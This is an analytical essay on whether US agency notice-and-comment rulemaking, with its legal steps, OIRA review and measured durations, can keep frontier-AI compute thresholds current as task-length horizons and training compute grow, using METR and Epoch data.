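# Speed of notice-and-comment rulemaking versus the pace of frontier AI capability change

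## How an agency makes a rule, and why agencies are said to be faster than legislatures

US federal agencies ordinarily make binding rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, answers them, and publishes a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out this procedure and lets courts review the result. Agencies use it to regulate air pollution, aircraft, workplace dust and much else. In recent years, lawmakers and legal scholars have asked whether agencies should also use it to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

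A rule about frontier models needs a test that separates them from other models. A test that picks out the most advanced systems this year may pick out ordinary ones in three years, or miss dangerous ones that developers built more cheaply. Several proposals therefore let an agency set and update the test, on the ground that an agency can change a rule more easily than a legislature can change a statute. How far that is true, and whether the difference is large enough to matter for AI, depends on many procedural details.

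### Statutes, rules and compute thresholds

Congress and state legislatures enact statutes, while agencies issue rules, also called regulations. A valid rule binds companies much as a statute does, but an agency can make rules only with power that a legislature has delegated to it by statute. The APA requires the agency to name its legal authority in its first notice (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). A court may set aside a rule that exceeds that authority, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* notes. So an agency cannot regulate frontier models, however quickly it can make rules, unless an existing statute gives it the power or Congress passes a new one that does.

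In *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock and colleagues (2024) describe a common arrangement in which a statute defines a term broadly and an agency issues a more detailed definition, which it can revise later.

In AI policy the detailed part has usually been a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the usual figure is 10^26. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used that figure as a placeholder, with 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It directed the Department of Commerce to replace the placeholder with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined 10^26 operations with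 a training cost above $100 million. From 2027 a state agency would have set the compute figure, but the dollar figure would have stayed in the statute, where only the legislature could change it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25 operations and lets the European Commission amend the number.

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate the figure before training and an inspector can check it afterwards. But compute is, as Bullock and colleagues put it, a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. When researchers find more efficient training methods, a model below the threshold can do what only models above it could do before. This is the main reason for wanting someone to keep the threshold current.

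### From draft to binding rule

The APA also provides for formal rulemaking, with trial-like hearings, but agencies rarely use it. They issue the vast majority of their rules by notice and comment (Garvey 2017, *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*). Section 553, which governs notice and comment, is short, and most of the procedural burden comes from other statutes, presidential orders and the courts.

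Work on a rule starts well before the public sees a proposal. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a teaching text, describes years of studies, planning and consultation with experts and affected groups before an agency drafts one. Agencies must also assess the costs and benefits of every "significant" rule under President Clinton's Executive Order 12866, *Regulatory Planning and Review* (Federal Register, 1993). A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, conflict with another agency's action, alter the budgetary effect of grants and similar programmes, or raise novel legal or policy issues. A first federal rule on frontier models would very probably qualify on the last ground alone. If a rule meets the $100 million threshold, the agency must also quantify the costs and benefits as far as it can and compare the rule with the feasible alternatives.

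The agency then sends the draft of a significant rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews such rules before publication. Under the 1993 order, OIRA has up to 90 days to review the draft, and the agency generally may not publish it until OIRA finishes or waives its review or the time limit passes.

After OIRA clears the draft, the agency publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and include either the text of the proposal or a description of the subjects and issues involved.

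The public can then comment on the proposal. The APA guarantees an opportunity to submit written views but sets no minimum number of days for doing so. The 1993 executive order calls for at least 60 days "in most cases", and President Obama's Executive Order 13563 (Federal Register, 2011) repeats that the period should generally be at least that long. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommended 60 days for significant rules and 30 for all others in *Rulemaking Comments* (2011). Agencies seem to follow this guidance. Minutes of an ACUS committee meeting (2011) record Professor Balla's finding that periods under 30 days are quite rare for economically significant rules.

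When comments close, the agency must consider them and explain its rule. The statute requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but courts have required more over the decades, and an agency that expects a lawsuit will answer every serious objection at length. The APA sets no limit on how long this may take. ACUS advises agencies to consider a supplemental notice to refresh the record if it has gone stale or circumstances have materially changed. An agency that is slow to answer comments on a rule about fast-moving technology may therefore end up seeking another round of them.

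A significant rule goes back to OIRA in its final form. OIRA again has up to 90 days to review it, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same information and the facts have not materially changed. The agency then publishes the final rule, which under the APA ordinarily takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. The Congressional Review Act of 1996, as set out in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Congressional Review of Agency Rulemaking* (2016), extends the wait to 60 days for a "major" rule, a category that includes any rule with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. This gives Congress time to consider a resolution disapproving the rule. If Congress enacts one, the rule has no force, and the agency may not reissue it in substantially the same form unless a new statute authorizes it.

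Each of these requirements has exceptions. The best known is the good-cause exception, which lets an agency skip prior comment where it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

### The legal minimum

The table below shows the time that law and settled custom set for each step. The middle column covers an ordinary rule, meaning one that needs no OIRA review, and the right-hand column covers a major rule, which needs that review twice. The two waiting periods run at the same time, so a major rule waits 60 days in total, not 90.

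| Step | Ordinary rule | Major rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and analysis | No set time | No set time |
| First OIRA review | None | No minimum, 90 days at most |
| Comment period | 30 days by custom | 60 days by executive order |
| Answers to comments | No set time | No set time |
| Second OIRA review | None | No minimum, 45 or 90 days at most |
| Wait before taking effect | 30 days | 60 days |
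| Sum of the minimums | 60 days | 120 days |
| Sum if OIRA uses all its time | 60 days | 255 to 300 days |

The minimum is therefore two months for a small rule and four for a major one. Even with OIRA's full standard review time, the total for a major rule is under ten months. OIRA can take longer, because the 1993 order allows one extension of up to 30 days with the budget director's approval and another, with no stated limit, at the agency head's request. A significant rule that falls short of "major" needs only the 30-day wait, so its minimum is 90 days. The statutory minimum is lower in every case, since the comment periods in the table come from presidential guidance and ACUS advice.

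These figures are unsuitable for planning because the two rows marked "no set time" cover the drafting, the economic analysis and the replies to comments, which make up most of the labour. Bullock and colleagues put the time from proposal to final rule at between several months and several years. Still, when a rule takes three or four years, the mandatory waiting periods add up to only a small part of that time. The rest comes from the work itself, caution about lawsuits, disagreement inside the government, or neglect, and each might have a different remedy.

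### The agility claim

Bullock and colleagues make the clearest case for letting an agency set the threshold. Legislation has more veto points, or stages at which someone can stop it, than rulemaking does. Because each statute takes so much effort, Congress can enact only a limited number, in limited detail, while agencies can issue many detailed rules and amend them more quickly. Agencies can also build deep knowledge of a narrow field, which is hard for congressional offices with many duties and small staffs. Bullock and colleagues therefore consider an agency's definition of "frontier model" easier to revise and better informed than a statutory one.

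Of these reasons, the veto points affect speed most directly. Expertise mainly affects whether the new number is a good one, and an agency has that expertise only if it can hire and keep people who understand frontier training runs. Amending a statute seems generally harder than amending a rule, but we can't infer much from that about how hard it is to amend a rule.

Two of the institute's staff have since treated keeping thresholds current as the main problem. In *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, a response to California's draft report on frontier AI policy, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete by default. It may cover large models that have turned out to be harmless, miss small ones that are harmful, or both. They name three obstacles to updating it: companies fear surprise changes, legislators fear that an agency will regulate things they never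 meant to cover, and the agency may lack the staff or knowledge. Their remedies are mostly familiar provisions to write into the statute at the start, such as a clause stating the law's purpose, reviews at fixed intervals, and a named updater with access to data and expert advice. The reviews will help only if the agency carries them out on schedule.

### Doubts about keeping the line current

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubt that an agency could keep criteria for models up to date (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Carnegie Endowment). Their main reason is that they think training compute is becoming a worse measure, rather than that rulemaking is slow. They think the law would cover the wrong models even if experts regularly revised the compute threshold.

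Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is o1, which OpenAI first released in September 2024, the same month Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason at length before answering, and its performance rose with the computing power it used when answering (inference compute), which a training threshold does not count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any precise definition of training compute must answer, such as whether to count the compute that generates synthetic training data, how to treat a run that fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and whether training ever ends if a model goes on learning after release. They concede that such questions have answers, but each has several, and the techniques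 keep changing.

They would rather regulate the company than the model. As an example of a trigger, they suggest spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They expect this trigger to need revision much less often, because the list of firms at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

Arnold and Bernardo take the other side on the measure itself. They accept that inference compute matters, but point out that when two models use the same amount of it, the one with more training compute tends to do better. For now, they prefer a compute threshold combined with other tests, such as capability evaluations, to a threshold based on the developer. Both papers date from 2025 and the disagreement is partly empirical, so it could shift with the next change in training methods.

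If the Carnegie argument by Ball and Ramakrishnan about compute is right, the easiest updates for an agency to make are the ones that matter least. Raising a compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 is a small amendment that an agency might finish in close to the minimum time the law allows. Replacing training compute with some other measure is effectively a new rule, with new analysis, new objections from companies that the old test had left out, and new legal risk. The agency may not even have the power to do it. Bullock and colleagues warn that a statute authorising an agency to update compute thresholds might not let it consider anything other than training compute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges also no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress can reduce the problem by delegating in clear and broad terms,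 although a very broad delegation invites constitutional objections.

### What the time buys

Much of this procedure is useful. Agencies learn from comments, which matters in frontier AI because the companies know far more about their own training runs than any regulator does. OIRA review takes months, but it can improve a rule and catch conflicts with what other agencies are doing. Public participation also gives some democratic legitimacy to a decision by unelected officials. Congress's process is slower and more demanding, but a statute has more democratic legitimacy and more protection in court.

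A court can also set aside a rule because the agency skipped a required step, and rushing a step is risky too. At an ACUS committee meeting in March 2011, Mr Osterman said that an unreasonably short comment period makes a rule easier to challenge. An agency that cuts 30 days from the comment period and then loses in court loses the time it saved, and may have to start again with a new proposal.

Agencies have quicker routes. An agency can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards, or invoke good cause to skip notice and comment. For changes that nobody is likely to oppose, *Direct Final Rulemaking* (Levin 1995) recommended that the agency publish a rule that becomes law unless someone objects within a short period, such as 30 days. A frontier AI threshold would be a poor candidate for this method, since a single company just above the threshold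 could stop the rule by objecting. Congress can also shorten or remove the comment stage for a particular subject, or set a deadline for the final rule.

To test the claim that agencies are faster, one must therefore specify what they are faster than and which procedure they use. An agency that takes three years to make a rule may well beat Congress and still publish a threshold fitted to models that developers have since retired. The procedure matters because an agency may go through full notice and comment or skip it under the good-cause exception, and a court may treat the resulting rules very differently.

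## What the studies of rulemaking time measure and find

The legal minimum for a federal rule is about two months, or four for a major one. Researchers who have timed actual rules report averages from seven months to four years. They measured from different starting points and counted different rules, so one can't apply any single figure from their studies to a rule on frontier models.

### The ossification debate

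Much of this research responds to a complaint by law professors. In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had grown so rigid and burdensome since the mid-1970s that agencies were avoiding it. He called this "ossification", a word he credited to Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). McGarity mainly blamed the courts. In the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington developed "hard look" review, under which an agency had to explain its decision in detail, consider alternatives and justify departures from past policy, or risk having the rule overturned. Presidents and Congress then added their own analytical requirements. Another law professor, Richard Pierce, wrote that an agency will seldom start a rule if it expects the process to take five to ten years and tens of thousands of staff hours, with even odds of the rule surviving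 in court.

In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Yackee and Yackee observed that scholars had widely accepted this account but hardly tested it. They collected the notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed and issued from 1950 to 1990, and compared the years up to 1975 with those after. If McGarity was right, the later period should have fewer rules, more abandoned proposals, longer delays, and more use of substitutes such as press releases and internal orders.

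The study supported only the prediction about delay. The department's yearly output of proposed and final rules rose by more than half. It turned nearly 88 percent of its proposals into final rules in the later period, compared with nearly 89 percent in the earlier one. Yackee and Yackee found no general move towards press releases or orders, though they call that test preliminary because no single source tracks such documents.

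The Interior Department's rules did take longer after 1975, however. Up to 1975, the department finished about 80 percent of them within 200 days of the proposal and about 90 percent within a year. After 1975, it finished only about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and took roughly two years to finish 90 percent. Whether this counts as ossification depends on what pace one considers normal. McGarity noted that the Federal Trade Commission took one to two years to make its rules in the 1960s, and he was troubled by rules that took five. By that standard Interior did well, because only 17 of its rules, under 1 percent, took five years or more. But the share finished within 200 days fell by half, which matters to anyone who hopes to revise a technical threshold quickly.

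Interior may also be a poor guide to AI, since many of its rules concern parks, public land and hunting. Its closest parallel to AI rules is probably the rules that list endangered species, which can depend on complex science and provoke political fights. The Fish and Wildlife Service finished a little under 60 percent of its endangered-species rules within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all its other rules.

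A larger gap in the evidence is that Yackee and Yackee could not count the rules that agencies were deterred from proposing, as they acknowledge. Pierce's argument is largely about those rules. He replied in the same law review with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*.

*Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell 2007) took a wider sample from the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of the rules federal agencies are working on. Using reports from 1995 to 2003, O'Connell calculated the average time from proposal to completion at eight agencies, counting routine and significant rules together. The Department of Commerce was the fastest at 215 days and the Federal Communications Commission the slowest at 882. The EPA took 599 days and the Department of Transportation 578. O'Connell concluded that rulemaking was not significantly ossified, although she saw a rise in rules issued without prior comment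 as a sign that agencies find the comment process burdensome.

The seven-month average for Commerce, which Executive Order 14110 later required to set the compute threshold, is less encouraging than it looks because it includes routine rules. O'Connell's further work with Jacob Gersen found that significant rules take longer.

### Longer clocks and costlier rules

Yackee and Yackee, like O'Connell, measured from the date the agency published its proposal, so their times exclude the drafting, the economic analysis and the first White House review. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, measured from initiation to final rule in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). GAO randomly chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. These rules took about four years on average, with a range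 of about one year to nearly fourteen.

GAO's sample of sixteen rules is too small to support a general average, and GAO cautions that it is not representative. GAO used case studies because officials said their agencies had little systematic information on the time and staff each rule required.

Two advocacy organisations, the consumer group Public Citizen and the libertarian Cato Institute, have produced larger counts. Both studied economically significant rules, broadly those that reach the $100 million threshold, and measured from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, but they came to opposite conclusions. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) reports an average of 2.4 years, rising to 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 for those finished in the first half of 2016. An article in Cato's magazine, *Regulation*, covers 361 rules issued between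 2005 and 2014 and gives a median of 401 days, or about 13 months.

Much of this gap probably comes from the choice of average. Public Citizen used a mean, which a few very slow rules can pull up. Those rules hardly affect a median, the time taken by the middle rule. Of Cato's 361 rules, 167 took less than a year, 154 took between one and five years, 34 took between five and ten, and six took longer. Cato did not publish a mean, but if, as a guess, the rules in those groups averaged seven months, two years, seven years and twelve years respectively, the mean would be about two years. The slowest 40 rules would account for more than two-fifths of the total time. So the two organisations may have been describing much the same process, with Cato reporting the typical rule and Public Citizen giving more weight to the slow ones.

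Cato also counted 22 rules that agencies had issued without a proposal and before any entry in the Unified Agenda. Without them, its median rises to 440 days.

Neither Public Citizen nor Cato is neutral. Public Citizen's president, Weissman (2016), told a House hearing on the EPA that the regulatory process was broken because major rules took a full presidential term. The Cato article argues that agencies face too few barriers to bad rules. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, accused Public Citizen of excluding data, setting arbitrary timelines and misreporting the Unified Agenda in *Shining a Light on the “Midnight Rule” Boogeyman* (Tanglis, 2016), a companion report on rules finished at the end of a presidency. Tanglis was also the lead author of the delay study, but the criticism does not automatically apply to it.

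Public Citizen's rising trend also calls for caution because the group sorted rules by the year in which agencies finished them. O'Connell found that agencies generally finish more rules in the last months of a presidency. If they clear a backlog of old rules then, the average age of finished rules will rise even if new rules move as fast as before. A single extreme case, such as the silica dust rule that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished in 2016 after more than 19 years, can also distort one year's mean.

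The table sets the five studies side by side. All of them stop the clock at the final rule or its equivalent.

| Study | Rules counted | Clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposed 1976–1990 | Proposal | About 65% done in one year, 90% in two |
| O’Connell | Eight agencies, reports of 1995–2003 | Proposal | Means of 215 to 882 days |
| GAO | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Initiation | Mean of about 4 years |
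| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | First Unified Agenda entry | Mean of 2.4 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First Unified Agenda entry | Median of 401 days |

### One rule on two clocks

The measured length of a rulemaking depends heavily on where the count starts. Suppose an agency begins work on a compute threshold in January 2020, lists the rule in the Unified Agenda that October, publishes the proposal in July 2022, and publishes the final rule in September 2023. Yackee and Yackee would count from the proposal and record 14 months, well within the two years they treat as a rough limit for healthy rulemaking. Public Citizen and Cato would count from the Unified Agenda listing and record 35 months, more than two and a half times Cato's median. Counting from the start of staff work, as GAO tried to do, gives 44 months.

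The Unified Agenda is also an unreliable guide to when work on a rule began. The Congressional Research Service's *The Unified Agenda* reports that agencies published about a quarter of the proposed rules it examined without first making a "proposed rule" entry. If the invented agency had skipped its October 2020 entry and first listed the rule in July 2022, Public Citizen and Cato would also have recorded 14 months. Agenda dates can also overstate the time spent on a rule, because an agency may list it and then do little work on it for years.

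For a threshold, the time between the agency choosing a number and that number taking effect would be a more useful measure, but no study in the table reports it. If the invented agency chose its number in January 2022, before sending the draft to the White House, and the rule took effect in November 2023, the number was already 22 months old. The agency could have updated it in response to comments, but only by reopening the analysis behind it.

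All five studies also time only the rules that agencies finished. Yackee and Yackee used the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a method from medical research that can account for patients who leave a trial early. They considered treating withdrawn proposals the same way but decided against it because agencies often drop a proposal without announcing when, or without announcing it at all. A rule that has been stuck for 15 years is therefore left out until the agency publishes it. The omission matters most around elections. O'Connell found that cabinet departments withdrew the most proposals in 1995, after Republicans had won Congress, and in 2001, when a new president took office. The averages don't reflect the chance that a rule proposed today will never be finished.

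The studies also leave out the effects of litigation. Cato excluded them deliberately because it considers litigation to be outside the regulatory process. Each of the other studies measures time only up to the final rule, so a rule that a court strikes down a year later still counts as finished.

### What makes a rule slow

Public Citizen's *Unsafe Delays* (2016) found that economically significant rules took 41 percent longer than the average rule. Those that began with an advance notice, an extra stage in which the agency asks for views before it drafts a proposal, took 4.4 years, twice as long as those without one. Where the agency also analysed the effects on small businesses, the average was 4.7 years. *Unsafe Delays* describes these steps as "associated with" longer rulemakings, and its data do not show that the steps caused the delays.

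Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, explains in Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* why it is hard to tell what delays a rule. An advance notice may slow a rule down, or the agency may issue one because it already knows that the rule will be complicated or contentious. The EPA takes almost four years to complete an economically significant rule, compared with about two and a half for the average agency, but it may have harder rules to write. Farber sorts the possible causes into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, and says he knows of no hard evidence on their relative weight, since most of them operate out of public view. He estimated that formal White House review took up only 3 to 9 percent of the total time for economically significant rules in the years he checked, not counting any time agencies spent preparing for the review.

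O'Connell and Gersen come closer to separating the causes, because they modelled several at once. Deadlines appeared to shorten rulemaking, and a change of control in the White House or Congress after the proposal lengthened it. But Congress may set deadlines mainly for rules that agencies would have hurried anyway. Deadlines also do not always work. Many endangered-species rules have a one-year deadline, yet the Fish and Wildlife Service took more than a year to finish about 40 percent of all its endangered-species rules. Yackee and Yackee, who could not tell which of those rules had a deadline, suggest that the service may face few consequences for missing one, or may find it too hard to meet.

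When GAO asked officials which requirements took the most effort, they named two old statutes: the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires the small-business analysis, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires public notice, comment and White House approval before an agency collects new information. An agency that wanted AI developers to report their training runs might well have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act too. The officials were less troubled by newer White House requirements, which they said their agencies either met already or regarded as good practice.

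Political priority seems to matter a good deal. According to the Cato Institute, agencies issued 61 major final rules under the Dodd-Frank financial reform and the Affordable Care Act between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, although Congress had completed both laws only in 2010. At the other extreme, OSHA issued four major rules in the ten years Cato studied, and they took a decade on average. Cato says OSHA moves very deliberately because it expects resistance from industry.

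The 61 rules are probably the best precedent for a quick AI rule under a new statute. But they are a selected group, because the count excludes any rule under those two laws that was unfinished at the end of 2012. Cato also argues that the analysis behind a rule is worse when an agency hurries.

### What the time changes in the rule

Agencies spend some of the added time explaining their rules. Yackee and Yackee found that the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words before 1976 to 3,206 afterwards, and the average final rule from 849 to 4,014. In 1959 the service could issue a rule on two national parks with a single sentence saying that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington. Long answers are not always good, but they let the public and the courts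 see what the agency thought of the objections.

Rules also change considerably between proposal and final version. *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (Leahey, Drexel University, March 2026) compares 954 proposed rules with their final versions. Leahey used software to find each sentence that states what someone must, must not or may do, and then looked for the same instruction in the final rule. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 survived in modified form, while agencies added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposal. Agencies rarely changed a "must" to a "may" or the reverse. Leahey infers that agencies mostly choose which proposed duties to keep and seldom edit them line by line.

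This method measures wording, so if an agency keeps a duty but heavily rewrites the sentence, the software records one obligation removed and another added. The 32 percent figure may therefore well understate how much of the substance survives. The comparison also cannot show that public comments caused the changes, because White House review, a change of administration or staff changing their minds could all alter a rule in the same interval. Survival varies widely between agencies, from about 57 percent at the Treasury to about 19 percent at Interior, and Leahey does not claim to know why.

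Interior's 19 percent is compatible with the earlier finding that the department finalised nearly 88 percent of its proposals, though the two figures cover different periods. The department's proposals usually become rules, but the rules often impose different duties from those proposed. An AI company that began complying with a proposed rule to save time could therefore prepare for the wrong requirements.

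An agency also has limited freedom to revise a proposal based on what it learns. O'Connell notes that a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that the public has had a fair chance to comment on it. An agency could probably raise a proposed compute threshold in response to comments. If it replaced compute with a different measure, a challenger could argue that the public had no notice of the new test, so a second proposal would be safer.

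## How far frontier AI moves while a rule is being written

Cato found that the median major rule took 401 days, and Public Citizen found an average of 2.4 years. How much frontier AI changes in that time depends on the measure. Researchers track the length of tasks models can complete, their scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), the compute used to train them, and how efficiently developers use that compute. All four have been rising quickly, but estimates of the pace differ enough to change what a regulator should expect.

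### Task length

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

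Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

The doubling time depends on which models are included. In January, METR (2026) put it at 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that the pace on the original chart is one doubling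 every four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a newer figure of 3.6 months and says models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal took both claims from another news outlet, The Information, so they are less reliable than METR's own January estimates.

A quantity that doubles every d days grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T days. With a doubling time of 131 days, for example, the time horizon doubles just over three times in 401 days, growing about eightfold. The table applies the formula to the legal minimum for a major rule, Cato's median, and a rule that takes two and a half years.

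| Doubling time | Growth in 120 days | Growth in 401 days | Growth in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 1.5-fold | 4-fold | 25-fold |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | 1.9-fold | 8-fold | 125-fold |
| 4 months | 2-fold | 10-fold | 180-fold |
| 3.6 months (November report) | 2.1-fold | 13-fold | 320-fold |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 2.5-fold | 23-fold | 1,200-fold |

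At the recent rates, the horizon roughly doubles even if an agency finishes a major rule in the minimum time the law allows. The table is much less informative for slow rules, because the longest doubling time is only a little over twice the shortest, but the projected horizons differ by a factor of nearly 50 after two and a half years.

If an agency had first listed a rule when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and then taken 401 days, Cato's median, it would have finished in September 2026, the month OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. By then the time horizon had grown from three hours to a work week, or about thirteenfold if a work week is 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between.

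### How far to trust the multiples

In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To measure a model, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and the best models had begun to solve the hardest ones. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration early in 2026 could have been a statistical artefact. In January METR had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks.

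The November update extends the range, but nobody can extend it indefinitely. If task length grew 125-fold from 40 hours, it would reach 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Timing a group of experts on tasks that long would take longer than most rulemakings.

Recent extrapolations have been too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes predicting in early 2026 that the time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an estimated 12 hours. If the November figure of a work week is right, the horizon is already about 40 hours, near the top of the predicted range.

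Critics object more to METR's tasks than to the curve. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative, and that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as dealing with other people, limited resources and costly mistakes. METR concedes much of this. It compares its human testers to new hires who don't know the project, and says experienced staff would probably finish faster.

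In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on real research tasks only if the tasks take people no more than about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are more than 30 times higher. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

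Naam makes a strong case that the level is too high, but a weaker one that the pace is slow. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of tasks of two to four hours in March, and 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours in October. Doing better on tasks twice as long after about seven months implies a doubling time of no more than about seven months at these modest success rates, which is close to the slowest row of the table. However, the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they give agents as the models improved.

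Even an accurate time horizon would not measure danger. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, and in its November tests models remained weak where the work needed judgment. For instance, METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful. Legal thresholds usually target particular harms, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model might become much better at long programming tasks without becoming more useful to someone making a biological weapon, or it might become dangerous through a small improvement in one skill. Thirteenfold growth in the horizon therefore doesn't mean thirteen times the risk, but it does suggest that an agency's evidence about what models can do may be badly out of date by the time its rule is final.

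### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The article on OpenAI's agents gives Epoch's estimate of recent growth as 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the index as 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. On that basis, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 130 days, and 16.4 points to one every 111 days. Both fall within the range in the table, but they don't independently confirm it, because the rule of thumb comes from comparing the index with METR's horizons.

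The pace may be rising. In another report of November 2026, which The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's version of the index (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace is rising, any fixed doubling time will understate how much models improve during a long rulemaking.

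Outsiders can't properly check this finding. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. Naam adds that part of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. An agency that relied on the 1.9 figure in a rule would also have a problem, because commenters would ask to see the data behind it.

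### How the 10^26 line aged

Compute thresholds go out of date as training runs grow. The main projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is that the compute of the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year, or about fivefold over 401 days and 45-fold over two and a half years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, which is about fourfold growth a year, or 32-fold over two and a half years.

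Maldonado notes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that no model on the market had crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations when the executive order of October 2023 set it. Bullock and colleagues estimate that the most capable models of late 2024 used at most 5 × 10^25 operations, half the threshold. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the training compute of frontier models doubles every five and a half months. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, is the first model above the threshold in Epoch's data.

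Epoch projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute by the start of 2027, and 235 by 2030. If investment booms and spreads across many developers, the totals are about 80 and 528. Even if investment levels off and few companies stay at the frontier, they are about 10 and 61.

A regulator might face more models than Epoch counts. Epoch includes only "notable" models, such as those that set records or attract many citations, and it counts each large training run once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are one entry because the company built R1 by further training V3. A law that treats each released version as a separate model would cover more. Another forecast, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), also uses Epoch's dataset, so it is only a partial check. Its summary gives a range of 103 to 306 models above the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25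 FLOP by the end of 2028.

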